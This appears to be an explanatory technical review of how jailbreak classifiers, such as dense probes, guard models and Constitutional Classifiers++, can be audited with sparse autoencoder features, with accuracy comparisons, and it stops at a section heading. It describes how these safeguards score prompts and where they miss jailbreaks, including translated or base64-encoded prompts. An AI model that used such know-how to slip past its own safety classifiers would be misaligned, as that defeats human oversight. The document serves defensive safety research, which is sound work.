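# Auditing and correcting jailbreak classifiers with sparse autoencoder features

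## Jailbreak classifiers, model activations and sparse autoencoders

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a bomb. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) distinguishes wrapper attacks, which embed a harmful request in a template, from re-writer attacks, which paraphrase it, often using another language model.

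A jailbreak classifier is a safeguard that works alongside this training. It scores each prompt or conversation as a possible attempt to obtain harmful output, and the operator blocks anything that scores above a chosen limit or sends it for closer inspection. These classifiers make mistakes, and the score alone doesn't show why. One way to look for the cause is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that rewrites the numbers a language model computes internally as a short list of active features, many of which people can name. If the features behind a classifier's score track something irrelevant, such as the formatting of an email, an engineer can try to remove that dependence by hand.

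### Guard models and dense probes

Some classifiers take text as input. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2, are separate language models that developers fine-tune (train further on labelled examples) to judge whether a prompt or reply is harmful. Anthropic's first generation of similar safeguards, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's output while the model was writing it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic text generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased compute use by 23.7%.

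Much of that cost arises because a second language model has to process the same text. A dense probe avoids it by reusing numbers that the guarded model computes anyway. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector h of d numbers for each token, where d is typically a few thousand. This vector is the activation. A dense probe is a linear classifier on it:

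s = w · h + b

Here w holds one weight for each coordinate of h, and b is a constant. The logistic function turns the score s into a number between 0 and 1,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

and the classifier flags the input when p exceeds a threshold. Training means finding the w and b that best separate harmful from harmless examples. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, for instance, took the activation at the last token of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and fitted a probe of this form to prompts from 18 datasets.

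*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with four billion parameters takes about eight billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

### False positives, false negatives and AUC

Suppose a probe gives three jailbreaks the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless prompts the values 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe flags the harmless prompt at 0.6, which is a false positive, and misses the jailbreak at 0.4, which is a false negative. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches that jailbreak and adds no false positives in this small sample, but on real traffic a lower threshold usually adds some.

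AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier ranks inputs across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The example contains 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one jailbreak and one harmless prompt. All but one are in the right order, the exception being a jailbreak that scores 0.4 and a harmless prompt that scores 0.6, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Fomin's probe reached an AUC of 0.996 on test prompts from the same datasets as its training prompts, and 0.912 on prompts from datasets not used in training.

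How many people a running system wrongly refuses depends on its threshold, so it can't be predicted from a high AUC alone. Operators therefore tend to start by deciding how many false positives they can tolerate. To compare their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that each one flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and then counted how many jailbreaks got through.

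### A deployed system: Constitutional Classifiers++

The system that Cunningham and colleagues built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a dense probe and a text classifier in sequence. The probe scores every exchange while the model is replying. When its score passes a threshold, the system does not refuse. It sends the exchange to a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, which takes both sides of the conversation as its input. The final score is a weighted sum:

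s_final = 0.55 · s_probe + 0.45 · s_text

A false positive by the first-stage probe only uses some extra computing time, since the second classifier can still clear the exchange. But the second classifier can't correct a false negative, because it never sees exchanges that score below the probe's threshold. The designers could therefore set that threshold low, and the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic onward.

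Unlike a one-off check of a finished prompt, such a probe has to produce a score at every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two conversations may open identically, then one turns to harmful detail and the other to ordinary chemistry. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a one-half probability of harm, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each token's loss in proportion to e^(s/τ), where s is the probe's score at that token and τ is a constant. Low-scoring tokens then have little effect on training, and a high score in a harmless conversation incurs a heavy penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 consecutive tokens in training, and used a running average in deployment, so that a single odd token would not set off an alarm.

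Anthropic tried the system in a shadow deployment, in which it scored real traffic without acting on the scores, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. The paper compares this with 0.38% for the original system, which overstates the probe's benefit. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design flagged 0.073% of production traffic, and two intermediate designs without a probe flagged 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final one. The probe's main benefit was reduced computing. The final system needs 3.5% of the older design's extra computing, against 27.8% for the best design without a probe. It also did better in adversarial testing.

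A faulty rule in the probe can therefore do harm both at the gate and in the final score. Cunningham and colleagues found in their tests that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. Knowing what the probe's weights respond to would help explain why.

### Why the weights of a dense probe are hard to read

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, so a large positive weight means that the coordinate pushes the score up. The classifier can still be hard to interpret because it is often unclear what a coordinate represents. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes many neurons in language models as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving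 each concept a direction that runs across many coordinates.

For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates and represents three concepts, with cookery in the direction (1, 0), chemistry in (−0.5, 0.87) and fiction in (−0.5, −0.87). The first coordinate is −1 for a prompt with chemistry at strength 2, fiction at strength 2, or both at strength 1. A probe with a weight of −2 on that coordinate adds 2 to the score in all three cases and subtracts from the score for cookery. Nobody could tell from the weight alone whether the probe had learned to raise the score for chemistry, raise it for fiction or lower it for cookery. A real model has the same problem with thousands of coordinates and an unknown number of concepts. Fomin gives this as his reason for looking for faulty rules among SAE features rather than raw coordinates.

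### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the directions. It consists of an encoder, which turns an activation h into a much longer vector z, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the activation from z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned constants, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry z_j is the activation value of one feature on one token. The column of W_dec that belongs to the feature is its decoder direction, d_j, a fixed direction in activation space that training usually holds at length 1. Written out, the decoder is a sum:

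ĥ = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_F d_F

The number of features, F, is many times larger than d, but usually only a few dozen terms are non-zero for any one token. In the toy example, an SAE that had learned the three directions would represent the first prompt as chemistry 2, cookery 0, fiction 0.

Training minimises two quantities at once:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on z)

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps the number of active features small. Shu and colleagues point out that without the second term, the network could reproduce its input without separating anything. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the feature values. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) penalises the number of active features directly. Its σ is JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature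 and sets any value below it to zero. TopK, another common choice, keeps the k largest values and discards the rest.

The SAE learns from general text or chat, without labels of "harmful" or "harmless". Someone must later relate its features to a classifier to connect them with jailbreaks. The training objective also contains nothing about meaning. Researchers hope each sparse feature will match a single human concept, and many do, but some don't. People or language models have to look at the examples that activate a feature most strongly before they can name it.

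### The error term

The reconstruction is never exact. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild is the error term,

ε = h − ĥ

and the full activation is the sum of the active features, the constant b_dec and ε. Researchers report its size as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does no better than always predicting the average activation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) models ε as a mixture of features that the SAE has not learned, dense structure that does not break into sparse pieces, and error that the SAE itself introduces. A wider SAE may pick up some of the missing features. McDougall and colleagues list the question of how much SAEs miss, and how much it matters in practice, among the open problems.

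Published reconstruction figures can make ε look much smaller than it is. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to a few extremely large activations, found in many models, that can place up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent overall score even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they compared, with 64 active features per token, this unexplained fraction ranged from 12% to 33%. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the overall unexplained fraction.

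For a classifier, the content of ε matters more than its size. A dense probe uses all of h, including ε, but a list of features omits ε. If ε contains some of the evidence for a jailbreak, the features cannot explain that part of the probe's score, and a classifier that receives only the features may be less accurate. Variance does not show how much evidence ε contains, because a small component of an activation may carry most of the information that separates harmful from harmless prompts.

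Delisle and Tan also found that SAE features depend on the training run. They trained SAEs on the same model from different random starting points and counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. "Important" here means that removing the feature harms the language model's predictions, not that the feature matters to a classifier. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, 73% to 99.5% of the top features recurred, so this step fixes much of the instability in the top features. The recurrence rate over whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%, however, so an auditor who trains a second SAE should expect a partly different set of features.

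### Public SAEs

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, and most researchers who study classifiers use SAEs that others have released. Gemma Scope 2, from Google, covers every layer of the open-weight Gemma 3 models at 270 million and 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Its SAEs have between about 16,000 and one million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active features per token. The million-feature versions are available for only four layers of each model. *Llama Scope* (2024) supplies 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each.

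Newer suites also cover Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, released SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active on any token. Six of the seven are base models, which have not been trained to act as chat assistants. A jailbreak classifier normally guards a chat assistant, so it matters whether an SAE was made for a base model or a chat model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers SAEs for chat-tuned Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, and every Gemma Scope 2 SAE comes with a variant that McDougall and colleagues trained further on chat data.

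Fomin tested probes on four language models but ran the feature analysis on only two, because only those had suitable public SAEs. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the probe that guards Claude, since they have no access to Claude's activations. That probe also joins the activations of all layers, which gave better results than using fewer, while an ordinary SAE handles one layer at a time. Gemma Scope 2 includes a few networks, called crosscoders, that span four layers. A single-layer probe on an open-weight model is still simpler than the deployed probe, so findings about it carry over only partly.

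### Three meanings of "without retraining"

Papers on SAEs often advertise that a method needs no retraining, and they do not all mean the same thing.

Feature-based interventions often leave the language model's weights fixed and change its activations instead. The Qwen Team steers a model by replacing an activation h with h + αd, where d is a feature's decoder direction and α sets the strength of the push. Assogba and colleagues defend against jailbreaks in a similar way. They encode h, shift the features that jailbreaks disturb, decode the result and add back the reconstruction error ε, so that only the shift alters the activation. These interventions change what the language model writes but not a classifier's decision rule.

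The phrase can also mean that the SAE stays fixed. Assogba and colleagues use SAEs that other groups had trained for interpretability, without adapting them to jailbreaks. A researcher can make the same claim even after training a new classifier on the features of a released SAE.

Here, "without retraining" means editing the classifier's learned weights by hand instead of fitting them again. Suppose a classifier on SAE features flags novelists because it has a weight of 0.8 on a feature for fictional stories. An engineer can correct this without retraining by setting that weight to zero and leaving the others unchanged. Deleting the feature and fitting the classifier again is retraining, since the other weights will shift to compensate, possibly putting more weight on another feature that also tracks fiction. Editing by hand avoids that shift and needs no training data. But the remaining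 weights were fitted with the deleted one in place, so the engineer still has to test the edited classifier on harmful and harmless prompts to see which decisions have changed.

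## Four ways to connect features to a classifier

An SAE turns an activation into features but doesn't classify the prompt. Researchers have connected features to a classifier in four ways. These differ in what classifies the prompt, which determines whether the features explain the classification or only describe the prompt.

| Arrangement | What makes the decision | What needs training | What the features account for |
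|---|---|---|---|
| Feature classifier | Learned weights, or a decision tree, on SAE features | The classifier | The whole decision |
| Written rules | Hand-written logic on SAE features | Nothing, if a suitable SAE exists | The whole decision |
| Dense probe with an SAE afterwards | Learned weights on raw activations | The probe | Part of the decision, or only the prompt |
| SAE on a guard model | The guard model's own layers | The SAE | Part of the decision, once tests show that the features affect it |

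### A classifier trained on features

A feature classifier takes only SAE features as input. Training sets the classifier's weights and leaves the language model and the SAE unchanged. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a 2024 Anthropic note, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues built such classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They took activations from the middle layer of an 18-layer research model and of Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had one million features. They cautioned that the results were preliminary.

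The SAE produces a separate list of feature values for every token, and a prompt may have hundreds of tokens. The classifier needs one list of fixed length, so someone has to decide how to pool the values. Write z_j(t) for the value of feature j on token t, and T for the number of tokens. One option is to keep only the values at the last token:

x_j = z_j(T)

The other is to keep the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in the prompt:

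x_j = max over t of z_j(t)

Suppose a feature for dangerous pathogens has the value 3.0 on the word "anthrax" early in a prompt and 0.4 on the last token. A second feature, for polite requests, is 2.0 on the last token and zero before it. Last-token pooling gives the classifier (0.4, 2.0), and maximum pooling gives it (3.0, 2.0).

Last-token pooling can work because the activation at each token draws on all the tokens before it, so the final activation may summarise the prompt. But the language model computes that activation to predict what comes next, so a topic from the opening lines may have little effect on it. Maximum pooling keeps the topic wherever it occurs, but discards position, so two features that fire in unrelated paragraphs give the same x as two that fire on the same phrase. Features also have more chances to reach a high value in a long prompt than in a short one.

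Bricken and colleagues found that maximum pooling worked better on all their synthetic datasets, while last-token pooling worked better on their "human" dataset. They were not sure why, but maximum pooling leaves about 100 times as many active features per prompt, and they suspected that the classifier used some of these to fit peculiarities of the synthetic text. Maximum pooling also helps an auditor, who can find the token where a feature peaked and see which words activated it.

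The classifier itself can have the same form as a dense probe, with one weight per feature:

s = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_F x_F

With a million features and far fewer labelled prompts, a great many choices of weights will separate the training data perfectly. Most of them spread small weights over thousands of features, and nobody could read such a list. Bricken and colleagues therefore added an L1 penalty, which charges the classifier for the absolute size of its weights:

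prediction loss + λ · (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_F|)

This penalty leaves most weights at exactly zero. Suppose that raising one weight from zero lowers the prediction loss by 0.3 per unit, and λ is 0.5. Each unit of weight then adds 0.5 to the penalty, which outweighs the reduction in loss, so the weight stays at zero. The more common L2 penalty uses the square of each weight, so it barely increases near zero. With a penalty of 0.5 · w² and the same reduction in loss per unit, the weight settles at 0.3. L2 therefore makes weights small without removing them, and Bricken and colleagues used it for their dense probes.

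A short list of non-zero weights is easy to inspect, but a zero weight doesn't mean that the concept a feature tracks has no influence on the classifier. If two features both track poisons, the L1 penalty tends to give one of them most of the weight and leave the other at or near zero. The second feature gets little or no weight because it adds little information to the first, but poisons still influence the classifier through the first.

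Only features enter the score, so the terms w_j x_j account for it completely when added up. How much a person understands from these terms depends on whether the feature labels are right. The explanation becomes incomplete if the designer adds other inputs to gain accuracy. Bricken and colleagues tried this by training a separate classifier on the error term ε and giving its predicted probability to the feature classifier as one more input. This closed the gap with the dense probe in cases where features alone had done worse, but part of the score then came from a number that nobody could interpret.

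The SAE also has to suit the text that the classifier will score. Many chat models are trained on conversations with tags marking the human's and the assistant's turns. Bricken and colleagues advise using those tags in both the SAE's training text and the classifier's prompts if the language model was trained with them, and in neither if it was not. Adding the tags to the classifier's data improved their results. Training the SAE on text with an unusually large share of biology also improved results, except on the "human" dataset. A general-purpose SAE may lack some features that a specialised classifier needs.

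#### Decision trees

A decision tree replaces the weighted sum with a series of yes-or-no tests, each checking whether one feature exceeds a threshold. Each result determines either the next test or the final verdict. A tree of depth two applies two tests to each prompt, but it can contain up to three tests and four endings because the choice of second test depends on the result of the first.

Bricken and colleagues show a simplified tree of this size. Its three features fire on mentions of contagious or dangerous pathogens, on ways to turn something into an aerosol, and on ways to keep a pathogen viable. All its thresholds are close to zero, so each question is effectively whether the feature fired at all. A path through such a tree can be stated in one sentence, such as "If the prompt mentions a dangerous pathogen and asks about aerosols, the tree flags it."

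In a weighted sum, one very active feature can push the score over the limit by itself. A microbiology student who mentions pathogens in every line might trigger that classifier, whereas a tree that also requires the aerosol feature would let the student through. A tree is also easy to edit by hand, since an engineer can change one threshold or one ending without changing the other paths.

The trees detected harmful prompts less well than logistic regression did, and the best-performing tree was too large to take in at a glance. Bricken and colleagues compared depths on held-out data and chose five, which allows up to 31 questions and 32 endings.

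#### Changing the SAE or the model

Some feature classifiers give up the fixed SAE. Malandri, Mercorio and Serino (2026), in *ProbeSAE*, start from an existing SAE and train it further together with a classifier on its features. They minimise three quantities at once:

reconstruction error + λ · (number of active features) + β · (classifier's prediction loss)

The third term pushes the SAE towards features that help the classifier, to narrow the performance gap between a dense probe and a classifier on features. The released SAEs include a set for detecting toxic text. However, the features may change during this training, so labels that people wrote for the original SAE may no longer fit. Nothing prevents the SAE from concentrating the evidence in a few features that mean little more than "toxic".

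The activations can also come from a model other than the guarded one. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes testing SAE-based classifiers for Rakuten on a small, separate model that processes users' messages. The classifiers were meant to find personal data, not jailbreaks, but the same design would suit an operator whose main model is closed or too expensive to instrument. The features would still explain the classifier's decision, but they would not show how the main model represents the prompt, which may matter if an attack works on the main model and has no effect on the small one.

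### Written rules over features

A person can also write the decision rule instead of fitting it to labelled examples. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) built such a filter for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. They trained their own SAE with 8,192 features on 1,500 harmful prompts, then used automated sorting to select 134 features that appeared to respond to meaningful content. The filter uses the features to return "block" or "allow", and the operator can then force a refusal or steer the model towards one. The language model stays fixed.

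Each rule starts from a predicate, a statement about one feature that is either true or false:

φ_r = 1 if z_r > τ_r, and 0 otherwise

A feature "fires" on a token when its value exceeds its threshold τ_r. Aswal and Hudelot tried several ways to set the thresholds, and the one that worked best for nearly every rule was the feature's mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation:

τ_r = μ_r + γ · σ_r

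For example, if a feature has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and γ = 2.5, it fires on any token where its value is above 0.12.

The rules then combine the firings. In a four-token prompt, for example, feature A might fire on the first token, features A, B and C on the second, none on the third, and B on the fourth. The OR rule blocks this prompt because at least one feature has fired. The at-least-k rule blocks it if the total number of firings across the prompt, here five, is at least k. The token-vote rule blocks a prompt if at least p features fire on the same token. Three fire on the second token, so the rule blocks this prompt if p is 3 or less.

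Aswal and Hudelot tested the rules on 250 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and 250 general-purpose queries that GPT-4.1 wrote. They also used GPT-4.1 to disguise direct questions as indirect ones. For comparison, they ran the guard model Llama-Guard-3-1B and counted how often the chat model refused or evaded without any filter.

| Filter | Blocks when | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
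|---|---|---|---|
| All-AND | All 134 features fire somewhere in the prompt | 0% | 0% |
| OR | Any feature fires on any token | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At-least-k (k = 8) | The prompt has at least 8 firings | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Total-fire (K = 10) | The prompt has at least 10 firings | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| Token-vote (p = 8) | At least 8 features fire on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | The guard model judges the prompt unsafe | 39.2% | 0% |
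| No filter | The chat model itself refuses or evades | 21.6% | 1.6% |

The printed formulas for at-least-k and total-fire are identical. If they are right, those two rows show one rule at two settings.

The OR rule fails because it has too many chances to fire. Suppose each token of harmless text has a 1% chance of setting off one of the 134 features, independently of the other tokens. A 20-token prompt then has an 18% chance of being blocked, and a 200-token prompt has an 87% chance. Counting firings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the count still grows with length. The token-vote rule requires agreement at a single point in the text, which is probably why it did best.

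The token-vote rule caught 197 of the 250 harmful prompts, about twice as many as Llama Guard's 98. But it also blocked 54 of the 250 harmless ones, a rate few operators could accept. Half of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, then out of 100,000 prompts the rule would catch 79 of the 100 jailbreaks and block about 21,600 harmless prompts. Fewer than four in every thousand blocked prompts would be attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers for Claude at thresholds that flagged only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Using the token-vote rule only as a first stage would not help much either, because it would send more than a fifth of traffic to the second stage and miss about a fifth of the jailbreaks.

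The comparison with Llama Guard also doesn't show which system would catch more jailbreaks at the same false positive rate, because each is reported at only one setting and their false positive rates are very different. Llama Guard's false positive rate of zero comes from only 250 prompts, so the true rate could be about 1%. The reported figures probably also overstate how well the rules perform, since Aswal and Hudelot searched many settings for the largest difference between the share of jailbreaks caught and the false positive rate, and they describe no separate set of prompts for making that choice.

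The way Aswal and Hudelot built the predicates may be part of the trouble. They trained the SAE only on harmful prompts and took the means and standard deviations from the same data. A feature therefore fires when its value is high by the standard of harmful prompts, whether or not harmless prompts reach the same value. The SAE also covers only the attention output of the language model's first block, and Aswal and Hudelot note that shallow layers mostly capture simple features. A feature that responds to particular words will also respond to them in harmless sentences.

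As with a feature classifier, the features account for the whole decision. The log could show which features fired and on which token, but this complete explanation would often be uninformative. Eight features out of 134 can be chosen in about two trillion ways. Any of those combinations triggers the token-vote rule, and nobody wrote or checked them individually. Every one of the 134 features also responded strongly to several categories of harm, so an engineer may not be able to tell from a list of eight what kind of harm set off the filter. Aswal and Hudelot leave rules that would block one named type of harm for later work. Those would be closer to what people usually mean by a readable rule.

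The second version of the system, renamed ConceptGuard, is a feature classifier. It replaces the written rules with a linear classifier whose weights are learned from labelled examples.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) also uses a filter without learned classifier weights, and runs it while the language model is still writing. It monitors features from SAEs made for base models. Because the filter isn't trained on labels, it avoids the mismatch between labels for whole exchanges and scores for single tokens, which Cunningham and colleagues had to work around. *NExT-Guard* reports better results than trained safeguards on benchmarks including Aegis and SimpST, and argues that the filter can adapt to new threats immediately because it needs no retraining. This holds only if the SAE already has a feature for the new threat. Otherwise, someone must train another SAE, which takes far more work than updating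 a small classifier.

### A dense probe that decides and an SAE that explains

Both designs above base the decision on the SAE's features, so they lose any information the SAE fails to capture, and detection often suffers. For example, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts. One alternative is to let a dense probe make the decision and use the SAE only to explain it. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* describes a two-stage system of this kind, called InterpGuard.

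The probe and the SAE take the same activation h as input. The probe returns a score, and the SAE returns a list of active features. Neither affects the other, so an operator can add the SAE to a probe already in use without changing any decisions. The SAE must be trained on the same layer of the same model as the probe, or its features will not describe the probe's input.

Running an SAE also takes much more compute than running a probe. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while the encoder of an SAE with 32,768 features needs about 134 million. The extra compute hardly matters if the SAE runs only on flagged prompts. But those include the false positives and none of the false negatives, so to find out why a jailbreak got through, an auditor has to run the SAE on prompts that the probe passed.

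Whether the features explain the probe's score depends on how the auditor selects them. The simplest method is to list the features with the highest values. For a prompt that asks for a scene in which one character poisons another, features for fiction and dialogue may top the list, with one for poisons further down. This list describes the prompt accurately but doesn't show which features affected the score. If the probe's weights are perpendicular to the direction for fiction, the fiction feature added nothing to the score, but a reader who saw it at the top of the list would probably conclude, wrongly, that the probe flags fiction.

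To explain the decision, the auditor has to use the probe's weights to calculate how much each feature's decoder direction moved the score. These contributions leave out the error term's share, but the auditor can measure it by applying the weights to ε, because the probe is linear.

The descriptive list is still useful when an auditor has many prompts to compare. If a feature for academic writing is active in 40% of the false positives and 5% of the harmless prompts that passed, it is worth investigating. The comparison only identifies possible causes, since the probe may be responding to something else that often accompanies academic writing.

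Correcting the probe is less direct than correcting a feature classifier, because the probe has no separate weight on academic writing that an engineer could set to zero. The engineer would have to change the whole vector w so that the probe no longer responds to that feature's direction, which would also change its response to any feature whose direction overlaps.

### An SAE trained on the guard model itself

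Many operators already use a guard model. A feature classifier or a dense probe could replace it but would not explain its mistakes. An SAE on the chat model it protects would not explain them either. If Llama Guard blocks a prompt, an auditor who looks up the prompt's features in the chat model learns about the prompt but not why Llama Guard blocked it, because Llama Guard never uses the chat model's activations.

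The alternative is to train an SAE on the guard model's own activations, collected over a large body of text. Finke and Zollikofer (2025) did this for Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M in *Training Sparse Autoencoders on Prompt-Guard*. The project began as coursework at ETH Zurich and uses an open-source package for training SAEs. Its code and trained weights are public. They say the same method works for any classifier compatible with the software of Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models.

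Only the SAE needs training here. The guard model stays fixed and gives its usual verdict, while the features show part of the computation behind it. How directly they explain the verdict depends on the layer. Classifiers of this type commonly end with a linear step from the final activation to the scores, so an auditor can treat features at that point like features behind a dense probe. Later layers may amplify features from earlier ones, cancel them or leave them unused. To determine the effect of an earlier feature, an auditor has to change it, rerun the remaining layers and compare the verdicts.

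Fine-tuning trains a guard model to separate attacks from harmless text, so the layers near the output may retain little other information. An SAE at those layers could yield features that amount to "probably a jailbreak", which only repeats the verdict. Earlier layers should retain more detail about the prompt's topic, wording and format, but their influence on the verdict is harder to trace. An auditor may therefore need SAEs at several depths.

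The training text also affects which features an SAE learns. An SAE trained on ordinary web pages will get few examples of attacks and may learn few features for them. Bricken and colleagues benefited from adding extra biology text, which suggests including a generous share of jailbreaks. The training text should also include harmless text, because a guard model's false positives occur on such text and the SAE has to learn the features that explain them from it.

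If developers fine-tuned a guard model from a language model that already has public SAEs, the auditor could try those before training new ones. Fine-tuning changes the activations, so the auditor would first need to check how well the old SAE reconstructs the guard model's activations on both attacks and harmless prompts. If the error is low, the old features would be usable, but people labeled them using the original model, so the auditor would need to recheck each label that matters to the audit.

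## Detection accuracy with features and with raw activations

Most published comparisons find that a feature classifier, whose input excludes the error term, is less accurate than a dense probe. The reported drop in AUC ranges from almost zero to 0.39, though in a few experiments the feature classifier is more accurate. Much of this variation comes from the experimental setup, especially the quality of the dense probe and how closely the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

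### Early results and weak baselines

In the first results, from 2024, Bricken and colleagues found that feature classifiers and dense probes were about equally accurate on prompts about biological weapons. With maximum pooling, features did as well as raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic test sets, while raw activations did slightly better on the "human" set for Claude 3 Sonnet. Features had their largest advantage on a test set of prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or rewritten in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The feature classifier reached an AUC of 0.96 on this set, and the dense probe reached 0.90. The dense probe's classification of a student's question about pneumonia also changed when the question was typed in text-message spelling, but the feature classifier's did not.

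*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) argues that the dense probe in that comparison was weak. Anthropic had used maximum pooling on both features and raw activations. This works for a feature, which is zero when its concept is absent, but not for a coordinate of the raw activations, which means little by itself. For example, if a prompt has two tokens with activations (2, −1) and (−1, 2), a probe that adds the two coordinates gives each token a score of 1. The pooled activation is (2, 2), which matches neither token and scores 4.

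A better dense baseline learns which tokens to attend to. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes with two vectors, q and v:

s = Σ_t a_t · (v · h_t), where a_t = e^(q · h_t) / Σ_u e^(q · h_u)

In the attention probe, the vector v scores each token, and q sets how much that token's score counts. Against raw-activation baselines that used only the last token, feature classifiers won 2.2% of the time when they also used only the last token and 19.6% with maximum pooling. When the baselines could also use the attention probe, the features' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and colleagues had no access to Anthropic's prompts, so nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the original result would hold against the stronger baseline.

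The pooling test was a side experiment on 60 datasets. The main study covers 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues kept the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. On raw activations they tried five methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks. To measure the benefit of having feature classifiers available, they picked the method with the best validation AUC for each task, once with feature classifiers among the candidates and once without, and compared the two picks on test data. They picked a feature classifier in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding feature classifiers to the candidates slightly lowered the average test AUC.

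Kantamneni and colleagues found that features brought no average improvement when training data was scarce, imbalanced or mislabeled, even though a short list of meaningful inputs leaves less room for overfitting. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels. On eight tasks with altered test prompts, features often did worse than plain logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English text, but only 0.64 when the test prompts were in French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. This is the reverse of Anthropic's result with translated prompts. A feature may track a concept across languages or only in one, and an auditor cannot tell which from a label such as "mentions of living rooms".

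The tasks range from spotting front-page headlines to recognising basketball players, so they bear on jailbreaks only indirectly. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the post that accompanied the paper, also objected that a concept may match a few features at one layer and none at another, in which case using layer 20 for every task would hurt feature classifiers much more than dense probes. However, the two lead authors, Kantamneni and Engels, did not start out biased against features. Their earlier post recommended SAEs for probing, and they later added a note at the top saying that their results had become "substantially more negative".

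Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reach the opposite conclusion, and their tasks include jailbreak detection and the screening of harmful prompts. They used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, added up each feature's values over all tokens, and replaced each total by 1 if it exceeded 1 and by 0 otherwise. A logistic regression on these ones and zeros reached a macro F1 above 0.8 and beat a probe on raw activations. (F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are really harmful with the share of harmful prompts flagged; macro F1 averages it over both classes.)

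In that comparison, the feature classifier used every token and the raw probe used only the last, so the gain may come from the extra tokens rather than the features. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the conversion to ones and zeros separately and found no significant benefit. Gallifant and colleagues also used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The training and test prompts therefore come from the same sources, which makes the test easier than classifying prompts in deployment.

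### Harmful intent and unfamiliar jailbreaks

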